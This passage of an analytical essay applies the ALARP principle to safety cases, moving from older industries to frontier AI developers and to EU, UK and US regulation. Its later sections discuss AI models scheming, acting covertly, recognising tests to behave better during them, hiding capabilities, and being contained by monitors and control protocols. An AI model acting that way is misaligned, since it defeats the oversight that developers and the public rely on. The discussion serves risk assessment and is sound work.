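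None of this fully answers the critics, because organisations keep producing bad safety cases. A contributor to *Measurement + Control*, another mailing list thread, believes that writing down one's reasons helps combat bias, but admits that the defence "that's not proper use of safety cases" gets weaker each time someone has to use it. If a method works only for organisations that were already careful, a regulator can't rely on it to improve the others.

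### Do safety case regimes reduce accidents?

Sujan and colleagues reviewed the use of safety cases in six British industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. They found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries had adopted them because it seems sensible to make one's reasoning explicit. Civil aircraft have an extremely low accident rate, yet their makers don't need safety cases to get them certified.

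The review was quick. Experts in each industry summarised that industry's literature between January and March 2011, two others checked each summary, and the results were discussed at a workshop. The researchers acknowledge that this method could miss information and introduce bias. But two of them, Habli and Tim Kelly, had spent years developing safety case methods, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence in favour of safety cases.

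The evidence they cite is mixed. A 2006 review of Britain's rules for major chemical sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that safety cases were still accepted there as the most effective approach, despite poor implementation, but this acceptance doesn't show that they prevent explosions. On British railways, serious train accidents per mile were already falling when safety cases were introduced in 1994, and they continued to fall afterwards. The government privatised the railways at about the same time, so the figures can't show how much of the later decline was due to safety cases.

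The best evidence in favour of safety cases concerns what companies learn from preparing them. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review for HSE by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that offshore safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether safety culture improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered *perceived* benefits, as its title states, and a well-run paper exercise could be expected to produce those too.

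Leveson has made the opposite claim, that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this claim. The North Sea figures Wilkinson cites don't settle the matter either, because they begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, and so can't be compared with the years before it. Figures for minor injuries are no substitute, because a platform with few minor injuries can still explode.

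Disasters are too rare to show quickly whether a safety regime works. Suppose a country has 100 platforms, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster every year, or one disaster a decade on average. By the 3/n rule, the regulator would need 30 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that a new regime had lowered the rate. Even if the regime had halved the risk, the chance of 30 years without a disaster would be only about 22%, so a regime that saved many lives would usually look like a failure or remain unproven.

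Researchers could instead study the steps in between, such as how many hazards engineers find while writing a case and how many they then fix. Habli and colleagues describe the existing evidence as "poor" and call for research that tests rival explanations of how safety cases change what people do. The main effectiveness study they discuss relied on published literature and on interviews in which practitioners described their own work. They also admit that a controlled trial is unlikely, because few managers would pay to assure the safety of the same system twice.

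### A new test in high-rise housing

Britain extended safety cases to high-rise residential buildings in October 2023, according to AmSECT, an American society for the specialists who run heart-lung machines. The change followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people. The Building Safety Act 2022 requires whoever is responsible for an occupied block in England at least 18 metres or seven storeys high to assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure, and to explain in a safety case report how they are managing them. They must take "all reasonable steps" to control those risks, wording that differs from the 1974 Act's.

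These cases could have several of the faults Haddon-Cave listed. Most of the buildings were built long before the law changed, so a landlord could pay a consultant to collect old drawings and describe the building as its architect designed it. Safety researchers at York advised against reconstructing the safety case an old system should have had. They recommended looking for the hazards it has now and fixing the worst first. In a tower block, this means finding out which fire doors no longer close. The residents probably know which ones, just as the ground crews at Kinloss knew how their aircraft leaked.

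It will be a long time before anyone can judge the regime by the number of deadly fires. The number of reports the regulator rejects will also be hard to interpret, since a high figure could mean that the regulator is demanding or that landlords don't understand what it wants. It would be more useful to know how often landlords installed or repaired something because of what they found while writing the report. Because there are thousands of buildings, researchers could also compare those whose reports the regulator had examined with similar ones still awaiting review, which they could never do with a handful of reactors.

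### The safeguard that nobody listed

Claims that a risk is ALARP are especially vulnerable to these weaknesses. To show that a risk is below a tolerability limit, a duty holder has to support one number, but to show that it is ALARP, the duty holder has to show gross disproportion for every safeguard it could still adopt. A safety case can show this only for the safeguards the duty holder has listed, even though the claim also covers any it has left out.

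The firm with the solvent tank adopted emergency drills and correctly rejected a second shut-off device and new offices, leaving about £30,900 of expected harm. Suppose nobody thought of a £3,000 vapour alarm that would cut that harm by a fifth, or about £6,200. The firm would have to buy the alarm even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, so its conclusion that the risk is ALARP is wrong even though every row of its table is still right.

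The list also gives firms a reason to search less carefully, because each safeguard they add is one more they may have to pay for, and a shorter list makes it easier to show that the risk is ALARP. An assessor can challenge a bad estimate for a safeguard on the list, but has no estimate to challenge for one that was left off. British Rail was heavily criticised for deciding against automatic train protection after calculating that the costs across its network far outweighed the benefits, but its critics could at least see what it had decided. Nobody at the MOD had to defend leaving a fire suppression system out of the Nimrod, because the option was not in the safety case.

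Confirmation bias can also distort the estimates for safeguards that are on the list. If a team already believes that an aircraft is safe, it will estimate that any new safeguard would prevent almost nothing, and almost any cost will then seem grossly disproportionate. The calculation will appear to justify the belief that shaped its estimates. Sujan and colleagues note that the Nimrod review examined at length the ALARP judgments of everyone involved and questioned whether they had fully understood the principle.

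A firm can estimate how many possible safeguards its list leaves out with a method biologists use to count fish. Two teams search for safeguards independently. Suppose one finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's safeguards, so it probably found about half of the total, which suggests there are 30. Together the teams found 25, leaving about five that neither has thought of.

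The estimate depends on the teams having different blind spots. If both consist of engineers with the same training, their lists will overlap more and the number missing will seem smaller than it is. The same would happen if both teams asked the same AI assistant for ideas.

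## Safety cases for frontier AI, judged by the ALARP test

In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed that frontier developers write safety cases, as the operators of reactors and oil platforms do. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to explain why a system probably wouldn't do serious harm in a particular setting. They focused on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The AI Security Institute began researching safety cases that year, and its staff have since built templates based on Clymer's work, as Feakins and colleagues recount.

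Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose an unacceptable risk. In HSE's terms, that is a claim about the tolerability limit. An ALARP claim also has to account for the safeguards that the developer left out, so a frontier safety case could meet Buhl and colleagues' standard without showing that the risk is ALARP.

### Incapable, contained or trustworthy

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) says that safety cases for frontier AI typically rely on arguments about inability, control or alignment. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model can't do the harm. For example, it might show that novices who use the model get no closer to making a biological weapon than novices with a search engine. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards such as monitoring would stop the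 model from doing the harm even if it has the ability. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to attempt the harm even if it could succeed.

If an inability argument is sound, another safeguard would remove almost no risk, so nearly any cost would be grossly disproportionate. But the argument holds only until the developer trains a more capable model, and it fails if the developer misjudges the current one, as OpenAI did in July 2026.

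The ALARP test is easiest to apply to control arguments, because a developer can work out the cost of adding a monitor and count how many simulated attacks it stops. The test is much harder to apply to an alignment argument, because nobody can say in advance how much another month of training would improve a model's intentions.

### Safeguards that get more expensive with time

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, argue that this research has adopted the term "safety case" but not enough of the method. Their main complaint is that it concentrates on release, when the developer tests a finished model, finds nothing dangerous and concludes that it can deploy the model. They want the safety case to cover earlier decisions too, such as what the developer puts in the training data, or whether it adopts a design that performs better but makes the model's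 reasoning harder to follow.

ALARP strengthens this complaint because the cost of a safeguard depends on when the developer considers it. Suppose that removing documents about dangerous pathogens from the training data would cost $2 million before training and avert $5 million of expected harm. ALARP would require the developer to do it. If the developer considers this only after training, it would have to retrain the model for $200 million, 40 times the benefit. It could then truthfully report that the cost was grossly disproportionate, although its own delay had made it so. A regulator should use the cost at the time a careful developer would have considered the safeguard.

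An example in the paper shows how easily an ALARP argument can be left out. The hazard is that a model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Feakins and colleagues observe that there is too much training data for developers to remove all the relevant information. The developer therefore trains the model on people's ratings of its answers, and then adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Finally, the person responsible for the risk may accept that, as a side effect, training on ratings can make a model flatter its users.

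This is only a basic sketch, and it does record what the developer did and in what order. But being unable to remove all of the dangerous information doesn't excuse a developer from removing some, and the sketch doesn't estimate what that would cost. The National Coal Board lost in *Edwards* partly because it lacked a similar estimate.

The researchers whom Feakins and colleagues criticise have a partial defence. Buhl and colleagues count design, training, fine-tuning and the addition of safeguards as development, so their proposal covers more than release. Clymer and colleagues deliberately limited their paper to deployment, but thought developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Design evidence is also weaker for AI than for aircraft, and Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of safety engineering's quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier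 AI.

That defence explains why the early work relied so much on testing, but a developer should still record which design options it considered and why it rejected them, since doing so requires no new science.

### Whether companies in a hurry will write them

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, predicted in 2025 that if very powerful AI arrives soon, companies won't produce high-assurance safety cases, meaning ones that establish with great confidence that the risk is very low.

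Events since then fit the prediction fairly well. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, but described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". OpenAI explained that each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. Time pressure is another obstacle. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that when two employees warned top executives months before the July break-in, the executives told them that tests had to proceed as fast as possible to release the models on time.

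Greenblatt's objection applies only partly to ALARP reasoning. A developer that can't prove its total risk is tiny may still be able to show that one monitor stops twice as many attacks as another for the same money. It can make many such comparisons in the time it would take to write a high-assurance case. But these comparisons don't establish whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and showing that it is requires high assurance when the potential harm is catastrophic.

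Greenblatt also thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This resembles Leveson's warning about confirmation bias. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development, and that safety engineers already condemn the kind that merely confirms a decision. But their reply describes well-made safety cases, and Greenblatt predicts that companies in a hurry won't make those.

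A developer could reduce bias in its reasoning by allowing the document to conclude that the risk is too high. A team that has to report its best estimate of the risk, whether or not that estimate is low enough, has less reason to slant the evidence. Its members would still want their training run to go ahead, so someone else needs to check their work.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's September guidelines provide such a check. According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the company requires a written safety case before it starts or continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. The case has to cover three sets of safeguards:

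- For alignment training, people and AI agents look for faulty practice tasks, especially ones on which a model could score well by cheating.
- For containment, staff strengthen the closed environments in which models run and the research systems around them, attack both continually to find weaknesses, and keep records that nobody can alter.
- For monitoring, the system must catch known kinds of misbehaviour. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

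Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and presents the findings in a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. The senior leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews.

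After a serious incident, OpenAI expects researchers to look for the cause in how it trained the model. Employees can request the original records and samples of the model's behaviour. The company promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and to publish its findings and improvements once the investigation ends. It was still implementing these guidelines when it published them.

The value of several vetoes depends on how independently the reviewers think. Suppose three reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they examine the run separately, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same document and the flaw isn't in it, the chance may be close to zero. The dissent report therefore matters more than the number of vetoes, because its author is supposed to look for what the document leaves out.

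The automatic pause has a different strength, which is that it doesn't depend on a reviewer's courage. It starts when a timer runs out, so no one has to disappoint colleagues and perhaps delay a product by choosing to stop a run.

### What an ALARP claim would add

A developer who followed the guidelines would have to write much more to meet the ALARP test. The guidelines don't use the terms of British law, which is not a flaw because they were not written to satisfy it.

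| What an ALARP claim needs | What OpenAI asks for | What a developer would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| A list of hazards | An argument about alignment training, containment and monitoring | A list that starts from possible harms, including unfamiliar ones |
| Rejected safeguards and their costs | A dissent report on holes in the argument | The price and benefit of each safeguard that the team left out |
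| A tolerability limit | A second assessment of the risk | A level of risk above which the run may not go ahead |
| Acceptance by an outside authority | Access for internal overseers and auditors | An authority with the power to refuse |
| Revision throughout the system's life | Pauses when a new flaw undermines the argument | One argument that continues after release |

The vetoes are harder to use without a limit. Suppose the training team estimates the chance of a serious escape at 0.1%, and the dissent report estimates it at 2%. A reviewer who believes the second figure still has to decide whether 2% is too high, under pressure from colleagues waiting to start. If the company had set a limit of 0.5% beforehand, the reviewer would only have to decide which estimate to believe.

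OpenAI could fill the second row with little extra work by asking the author of each dissent report to name the safeguards the team could have added and estimate roughly what each would cost. The team would then have to explain why it rejected them.

OpenAI lets auditors check whether its argument is sound, but only its own employees can veto a run. The British offshore rules go further and require someone outside the company to accept the safety case.

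The guidelines most closely resemble ALARP in how they handle revision. If someone discovers a new vulnerability that could invalidate a safety case, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run.

Other documents cover later stages of the model's life. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released. It also applies to some models used internally, but only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. An ALARP argument would have to consider these stages together, because a developer may be relying on expensive filters at release to make up for a problem it could have fixed cheaply during training.

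### When is "under 1%" low enough?

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, used deliberative alignment to make models less likely to scheme, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Feakins and colleagues report that this training cut the risk from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest the developer may accept the remainder as residual risk, but don't work out what would justify this.

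If one round of training removed nine-tenths of the problem, that is some reason to expect another round to help, so the size of the improvement doesn't justify stopping.

To judge whether another safeguard is worth its cost, the developer must first estimate real-world harm from the rate of covert action in tests. In an invented example, a developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a year, and one task in 1,000 presents a temptation like those in the tests. At a rate of 1%, the agents would act covertly 100 times a year. If the average harm to other people is $50,000 per act, the expected harm is $5 million a year.

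The developer is considering two further safeguards. Extra monitoring would cost $4 million a year and stop 80% of the harm. Another round of training would cost $20 million and halve the rate for the year that the model is in use.

| Safeguard, in the order considered | Cost | Expected harm averted | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $4 million | $4 million | 1 |
| Then more training | $20 million | $0.5 million | 40 |
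| More training | $20 million | $2.5 million | 8 |
| Then monitoring | $4 million | $2 million | 2 |

If the developer considers monitoring first, it must adopt the monitoring but may leave out the training under any disproportion factor HSE has cited. If it considers training first and uses a factor of 10, it must adopt both and spend $24 million instead of $4 million. It makes sense to begin with the safeguard that averts the most harm per dollar. The developer may then stop training at 1%, but only because it has installed a monitor that deals with most of what is left.

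An average of $50,000 could also include a few disasters. If the first round of training mainly stopped models from telling small lies about unfinished work, the remaining covert acts would be worse than the ones it prevented. The developer would have to group covert acts by severity, as the weld inspectors did with cracks and gas bubbles.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation assumes that a model behaves in use as it did in the tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, call for tracking whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

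A developer can estimate how much difference this could make. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If m is the rate of misbehaviour that the developer measures, and a is the share of tests that the model recognises, the rate when the model thinks the situation is real is

u = m / (1 − a)

For a measured rate of 1%, the results are as follows.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Rate when it thinks the situation is real |
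|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 95% | 20% |

If the model's true rate was 10% before the training and it now recognises 90% of the tests, the training may have improved only its behaviour in tests. The formula gives a worst case, because some models might behave equally well whether or not they recognised a test. A model may also mistake real work for a test and behave well for that reason.

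Recognition can change what ALARP requires. If the true rate in the previous example were 5% instead of 1%, the expected harm would be $25 million a year. Monitoring would reduce that to $5 million, and the extra training would halve the remainder, averting $2.5 million. The training would cost eight times its benefit, which is below a disproportion factor of 10, so the developer would now have to do it. But the developer could be misled again if it checked the new training with the same tests.

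Running more tests doesn't solve this problem, because the 3/n rule holds for real use only if the tests resemble it. If they don't, even a million more tests would give the developer a more precise estimate only of how the model behaves in tests.

Inability arguments have a similar weakness because an AI system might conceal dangerous capabilities, as Stelling and colleagues note. Control arguments can be stronger because testing them doesn't depend on the model revealing its intentions. A developer can assume that the model will try to cause harm, have a team of people plan the attack for it, and test whether the safeguards stop it. However, the team may miss an attack that the model would find.

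For an alignment argument, the developer also needs evidence from real work. OpenAI's plan to keep unalterable records of its internal agents would let researchers compare how the agents behave in everyday work and in tests. This evidence is only as good as people's ability to follow what a model is doing. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three former OpenAI safety researchers, write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that this ability is getting worse.

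### What developers have committed themselves to

In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company whose commitments matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

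These scores measure published commitments, not safety. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. A careful company that wrote little down would score badly. The scores also predate Anthropic's policy of February 2026 and OpenAI's September guidelines.

The assessment found gaps that matter for any ALARP claim. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, so their hazard lists are probably incomplete. The companies' plans for preventing loss of control mostly described research still to be done.

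Governance had the largest gap between the median score (20%) and the score for the best commitments combined (75%). Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and it was often unclear who could veto a decision. OpenAI's guidelines have since named people who can. Writing down who has a veto takes almost no effort, so a developer could hardly call it a grossly disproportionate sacrifice. If another company has already made a commitment, that is also good evidence that the commitment is practicable.

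California's law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to pause when a model passes a stated threshold is much easier to violate than a statement that the company "may consider" pausing.

Even a much higher score wouldn't establish that a risk was ALARP. Under the approach behind the criteria, a developer states its risk tolerance, chooses safeguards to keep the residual risk below it, and pauses if it can't. This would provide a tolerability limit, but not a list of rejected safeguards and their costs.

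### Whether staff can disagree

A dissent report is only useful if its author feels free to tell senior colleagues they are wrong. Less than two weeks after OpenAI published its guidelines, it confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led OpenAI's safety cases programme. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the July break-in. Balesni was among the first researchers to notice that models were becoming aware of tests.

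OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details publicly.

The three dispute this. Korbak and colleagues write that they acted within their jobs and the company's norms at the time, and that the policies for the July investigation were still being developed while it was under way. Chan reports that Korbak was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, says this involved checking with managers and removing sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had been given access to an executive's email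 for recruiting. The letter says Wang opened a sensitive message by accident, reported it within minutes and asked again for the access to be removed. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company that had just suffered a serious security failure had good reason to be strict about sensitive information, and an employee can raise a valid concern and also break a rule. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend entirely on who is right. If they can't tell what led to the dismissals, some will avoid anything similar, including frank conversations with outside evaluators. A dissent report that finds nothing wrong is therefore reassuring only if its author could have safely reported serious problems.

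Feakins and colleagues criticise a proposal that treats arguments about a developer's organisation and culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest that a safe organisation matters even more for more capable systems. The dispute at OpenAI supports their view, because one of the main safeguards in its guidelines is a person's willingness to disagree.

Before July, executives ignored warnings from two employees. If either had written a formal dissent report, the training team would have had to respond, and the reviewers could have read both sides before deciding. Under ALARP, a written warning also makes it harder to claim that the risk was unforeseeable.

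Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned around the same time and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. On a British nuclear site, ONR can examine the safety case regardless of what managers think of the person who raised a concern. Frontier developers have no equivalent regulator, so their staff depend more on company rules.

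Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its 12 September promise to give independent evaluators the kind of continuing access employees have. OpenAI could also let whoever writes a dissent report send it straight to the board's safety committee. Outside evaluators could write some of the reports. OpenAI couldn't fire them for an unwelcome conclusion, though it could decline to invite them back.

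## Who may accept the risk on behalf of others

Outside evaluators can tell a developer that its model is too dangerous, but the developer still decides whether to accept the risk. The people who would suffer from a cyberattack on their hospital may never have used the model. They haven't agreed to the risk, and they get no share of what the developer saves by leaving out a safeguard.

The ALARP test is awkward in the same way, because the duty holder makes the first judgment about a danger to other people. Say a safeguard would cost a company $50 million and avert $30 million of expected harm to outsiders. The company expects to pay only $3 million of that in compensation, since few victims could trace their injuries to the company. If it considers only its own money, it will reject the safeguard. Under ALARP with a disproportion factor of 2, it must adopt the safeguard, because the cost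 is about 1.7 times the harm it would avert.

British law can leave this judgment to an employer because others can overrule it. The employer owes a legal duty to the people at risk and has to prove that a further safeguard was not reasonably practicable. An HSE inspector who disagrees can serve a notice requiring improvements or, if someone could be seriously injured, a notice prohibiting the work. The employer may appeal to a tribunal, but ignoring the notice is a crime. Without the duty and the regulator, "ALARP" would only be the company's own description of its decision.

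### When the developer is the judge

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company decides whether to accept residual risk. OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do. The top tier for cyberattacks, for example, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI then considers how likely and how large the harm would be, whether its safeguards are sufficient, and how much margin to leave for error. If the residual risk is above "acceptable levels", it doesn't deploy the model without further safeguards. When it accepts the risk, it records why and what could make that reasoning out of date.

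OpenAI has sometimes been cautious, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. But its framework gives no figure for the maximum acceptable probability of severe harm, and it doesn't require the company to estimate the cost of the safeguards it left out. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree before the company proceeds with the model.

A developer has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of a hospital's patients, even if it might use such a framework conscientiously and decide better than a poorly staffed regulator would. The European Commission wrote in 2000 that deciding what risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility" (quoted in Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023, *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees, and wants the government to make these decisions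 and answer to Parliament for them.

### Wrong advice on a factory floor

In most workplaces several companies share control of an assistant, so the law also has to divide the duty between them. For example, a technician who needs to clear a jam from a hydraulic press might use a tablet to ask an assistant that a British software firm has built on an American developer's model. The assistant says to switch off the electricity and lift the guard, but doesn't mention releasing the pressure stored in the hydraulic system. The press closes and the technician loses two fingers.

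The factory's position under the Health and Safety at Work Act is the clearest. Section 2 requires an employer to protect its employees so far as is reasonably practicable, including through safe systems of work, training and supervision. The factory chose to let technicians consult the assistant, so it can't avoid liability by blaming the assistant's answer. It would have to prove that it had taken the reasonably practicable precautions, such as a written procedure for releasing the pressure and a rule against asking the assistant about it. If the injured person worked for a contractor, section 3 would impose a similar duty. Section 7 requires employees to take reasonable care, but it is hard to call a technician careless for following a tool that the employer provided.

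The software firm's position depends on section 6, which covers "articles for use at work". The Act defines these as plant designed for people to use at work, or components of such plant, and "plant" includes machinery, equipment and appliances. Software that controls the press would easily count as a component. An assistant on a tablet is not part of the press and produces only words, so section 6 would cover it only if a court accepted that it was equipment. A minister gave the government's view that section 6 covers AI software in answer to a parliamentary question, but that answer doesn't bind a court.

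Sales law offers an unhelpful precedent. In *St Albans City and District Council v International Computers Ltd* (1996), about faulty software for a local tax, Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disk carrying a program was "goods" but the program itself was not. The Act also defines supply as sale, lease, hire or hire purchase, terms that don't easily describe an online subscription. They fit the developer even less well, since it may never have dealt with the factory. Parliament could settle the matter by adding software to the Act's definitions, as the EU did for compensation claims in its 2024 product liability directive.

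If section 6 does apply, the software firm can't simply pass its duty to the factory in the small print. The Act relieves a supplier, to a reasonable extent, of its duty to make the article safe if the customer undertakes in writing to take specified steps that are sufficient to make it safe. A clause such as "You agree to check all outputs" specifies no steps, and checking wouldn't make the press safe if the technician had no way of knowing that a step was missing. Even with a proper undertaking, the supplier must still test the product and provide adequate information.

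### Dividing the duty

Each of the three companies knows something the others don't.

| | Factory | Software firm | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it knows about the hazard | How the press works and who uses it | What customers ask and which manuals the assistant can consult | How often the model leaves out steps in tests |
| Safeguards it controls | Isolation procedures, training and limits on use | Restricting answers to approved manuals | Training the model and giving notice of changes |
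| Incidents it sees | Injuries and near misses on its own site | Complaints, and perhaps conversations, from every customer | Patterns across products, if its customers let it look |

The division matters because the same safeguard can be too expensive for one company and cheap for another. Each factory that uses the assistant might have a 1 in 500 chance a year of an injury like the technician's, which at £300,000 per injury is £600 of expected harm a year. Restricting the assistant's answers to approved manuals would halve that harm, a benefit of £1,500 over five years. If a factory had to build the restriction itself for £6,000, the cost would be four times the benefit. The factory could then leave it out if ALARP required spending only up to three times the benefit.

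The software firm could build the restriction once for £150,000 and give it to all 400 factories that use its software. This would avert £600,000 of expected harm over the five years, four times its cost, so the firm would have to provide it even under ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If only the factories owe a duty, all 400 may correctly conclude that they needn't act, and no one builds the restriction. The factories could demand it together, but only if they notice that they share the problem.

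A British employer must report an amputation to the Health and Safety Executive, but doesn't normally have to report a wrong answer from an AI assistant that a technician spotted in time. Ten factories could each see one such answer and treat it as an oddity. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act requires a supplier to tell customers about a serious risk once it learns of one, but the supplier may depend on factories to report it. Contracts should therefore require factories to pass near misses to the software firm, and the firm to pass them to the AI developer.

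In practice, developers often push responsibility onto the organisations that deploy their systems. MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights complain in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to these organisations, which often have less power and are worse placed to prevent harm. They want whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. That could be the software firm when a pressure-release step is missing, though the factory is still responsible for a press with a broken guard.

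### Europe's "technically feasible"

Article 9 of the EU AI Act deals with residual risk from "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select recruits, but it does not apply to every general-purpose assistant. Under the final wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the residual risk from each hazard and from the system overall must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. An earlier paragraph, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, limits the article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users technical information.

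The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, as amended by a law called the Digital Omnibus. That law postponed the EU's high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts.

The Commission's first draft would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued against this in 2023, drawing on the history of medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that treated "as far as possible" as roughly equivalent to ALARP. The revised standard ruled out economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk, and one piece of industry advice was to put the economic analysis in a separate document.

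They argue that a provider has to stop somewhere, because it can always add one more safeguard. If it may not mention cost, it will stop at the "state of the art", a vague phrase that can mean little more than current industry practice, which large technology companies strongly influence. In early 2023 Google announced that it would "recalibrate" how much AI risk it accepted, because it was afraid of losing ground to OpenAI. Cost and competition therefore shape the standard anyway, without anyone having to justify their influence.

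Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's draft, which introduced reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a possible "third way". Providers would weigh cost openly but give safety more weight. A disproportion factor that rises with the risk would also suit AI, which poses some unlikely but very grave dangers. The two concede that companies have an incentive to resolve every doubt in favour of lower costs, and that the wording "as far as possible" at least signals that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. They therefore want regulators and affected groups to help decide what is acceptable, because they doubt that the industry insiders who dominate standards bodies have the legitimacy to do so.

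Unlike ALARP alone, they would also let a regulator reject a system whose benefits don't justify its risks, even when its maker has reduced those risks as far as it can.

The final wording reflects only part of this advice. "Technically feasible" doesn't mention cost, so a provider that wants to consider it has to rely on the references to reasonableness and balance elsewhere in the article. "Judged to be acceptable" doesn't specify who judges, and for many high-risk systems the provider assesses its own compliance.

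### The EU code for general-purpose models

The most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules, and developers can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's safety chapter requires a signatory to set its own criteria for accepting each large-scale risk. These are normally measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The signatory must justify the criteria and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards. It may develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

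OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy this code, which is why the framework has tiers and margins. But OpenAI describes most of its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", and it is still developing a way to assess harmful manipulation.

In Europe, however, a regulator can reject a developer's decision to accept a risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. But the code doesn't oblige developers to keep adding safeguards until the next one would be grossly disproportionate.

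The Commission must also be told about failures. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident focuses on AI systems and fits frontier models badly. A literal reading can exclude an incident that causes no physical damage. The Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity breaches.

### American laws that require disclosure

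Three American states have laws regulating frontier developers. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. It also requires them to report serious incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It is the first to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

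In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain California's approach. The state trusts companies to design their own ways of managing risk but makes them disclose the evidence, and public bodies check what the companies say. One purpose is to produce better evidence for later laws. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step and think California must strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

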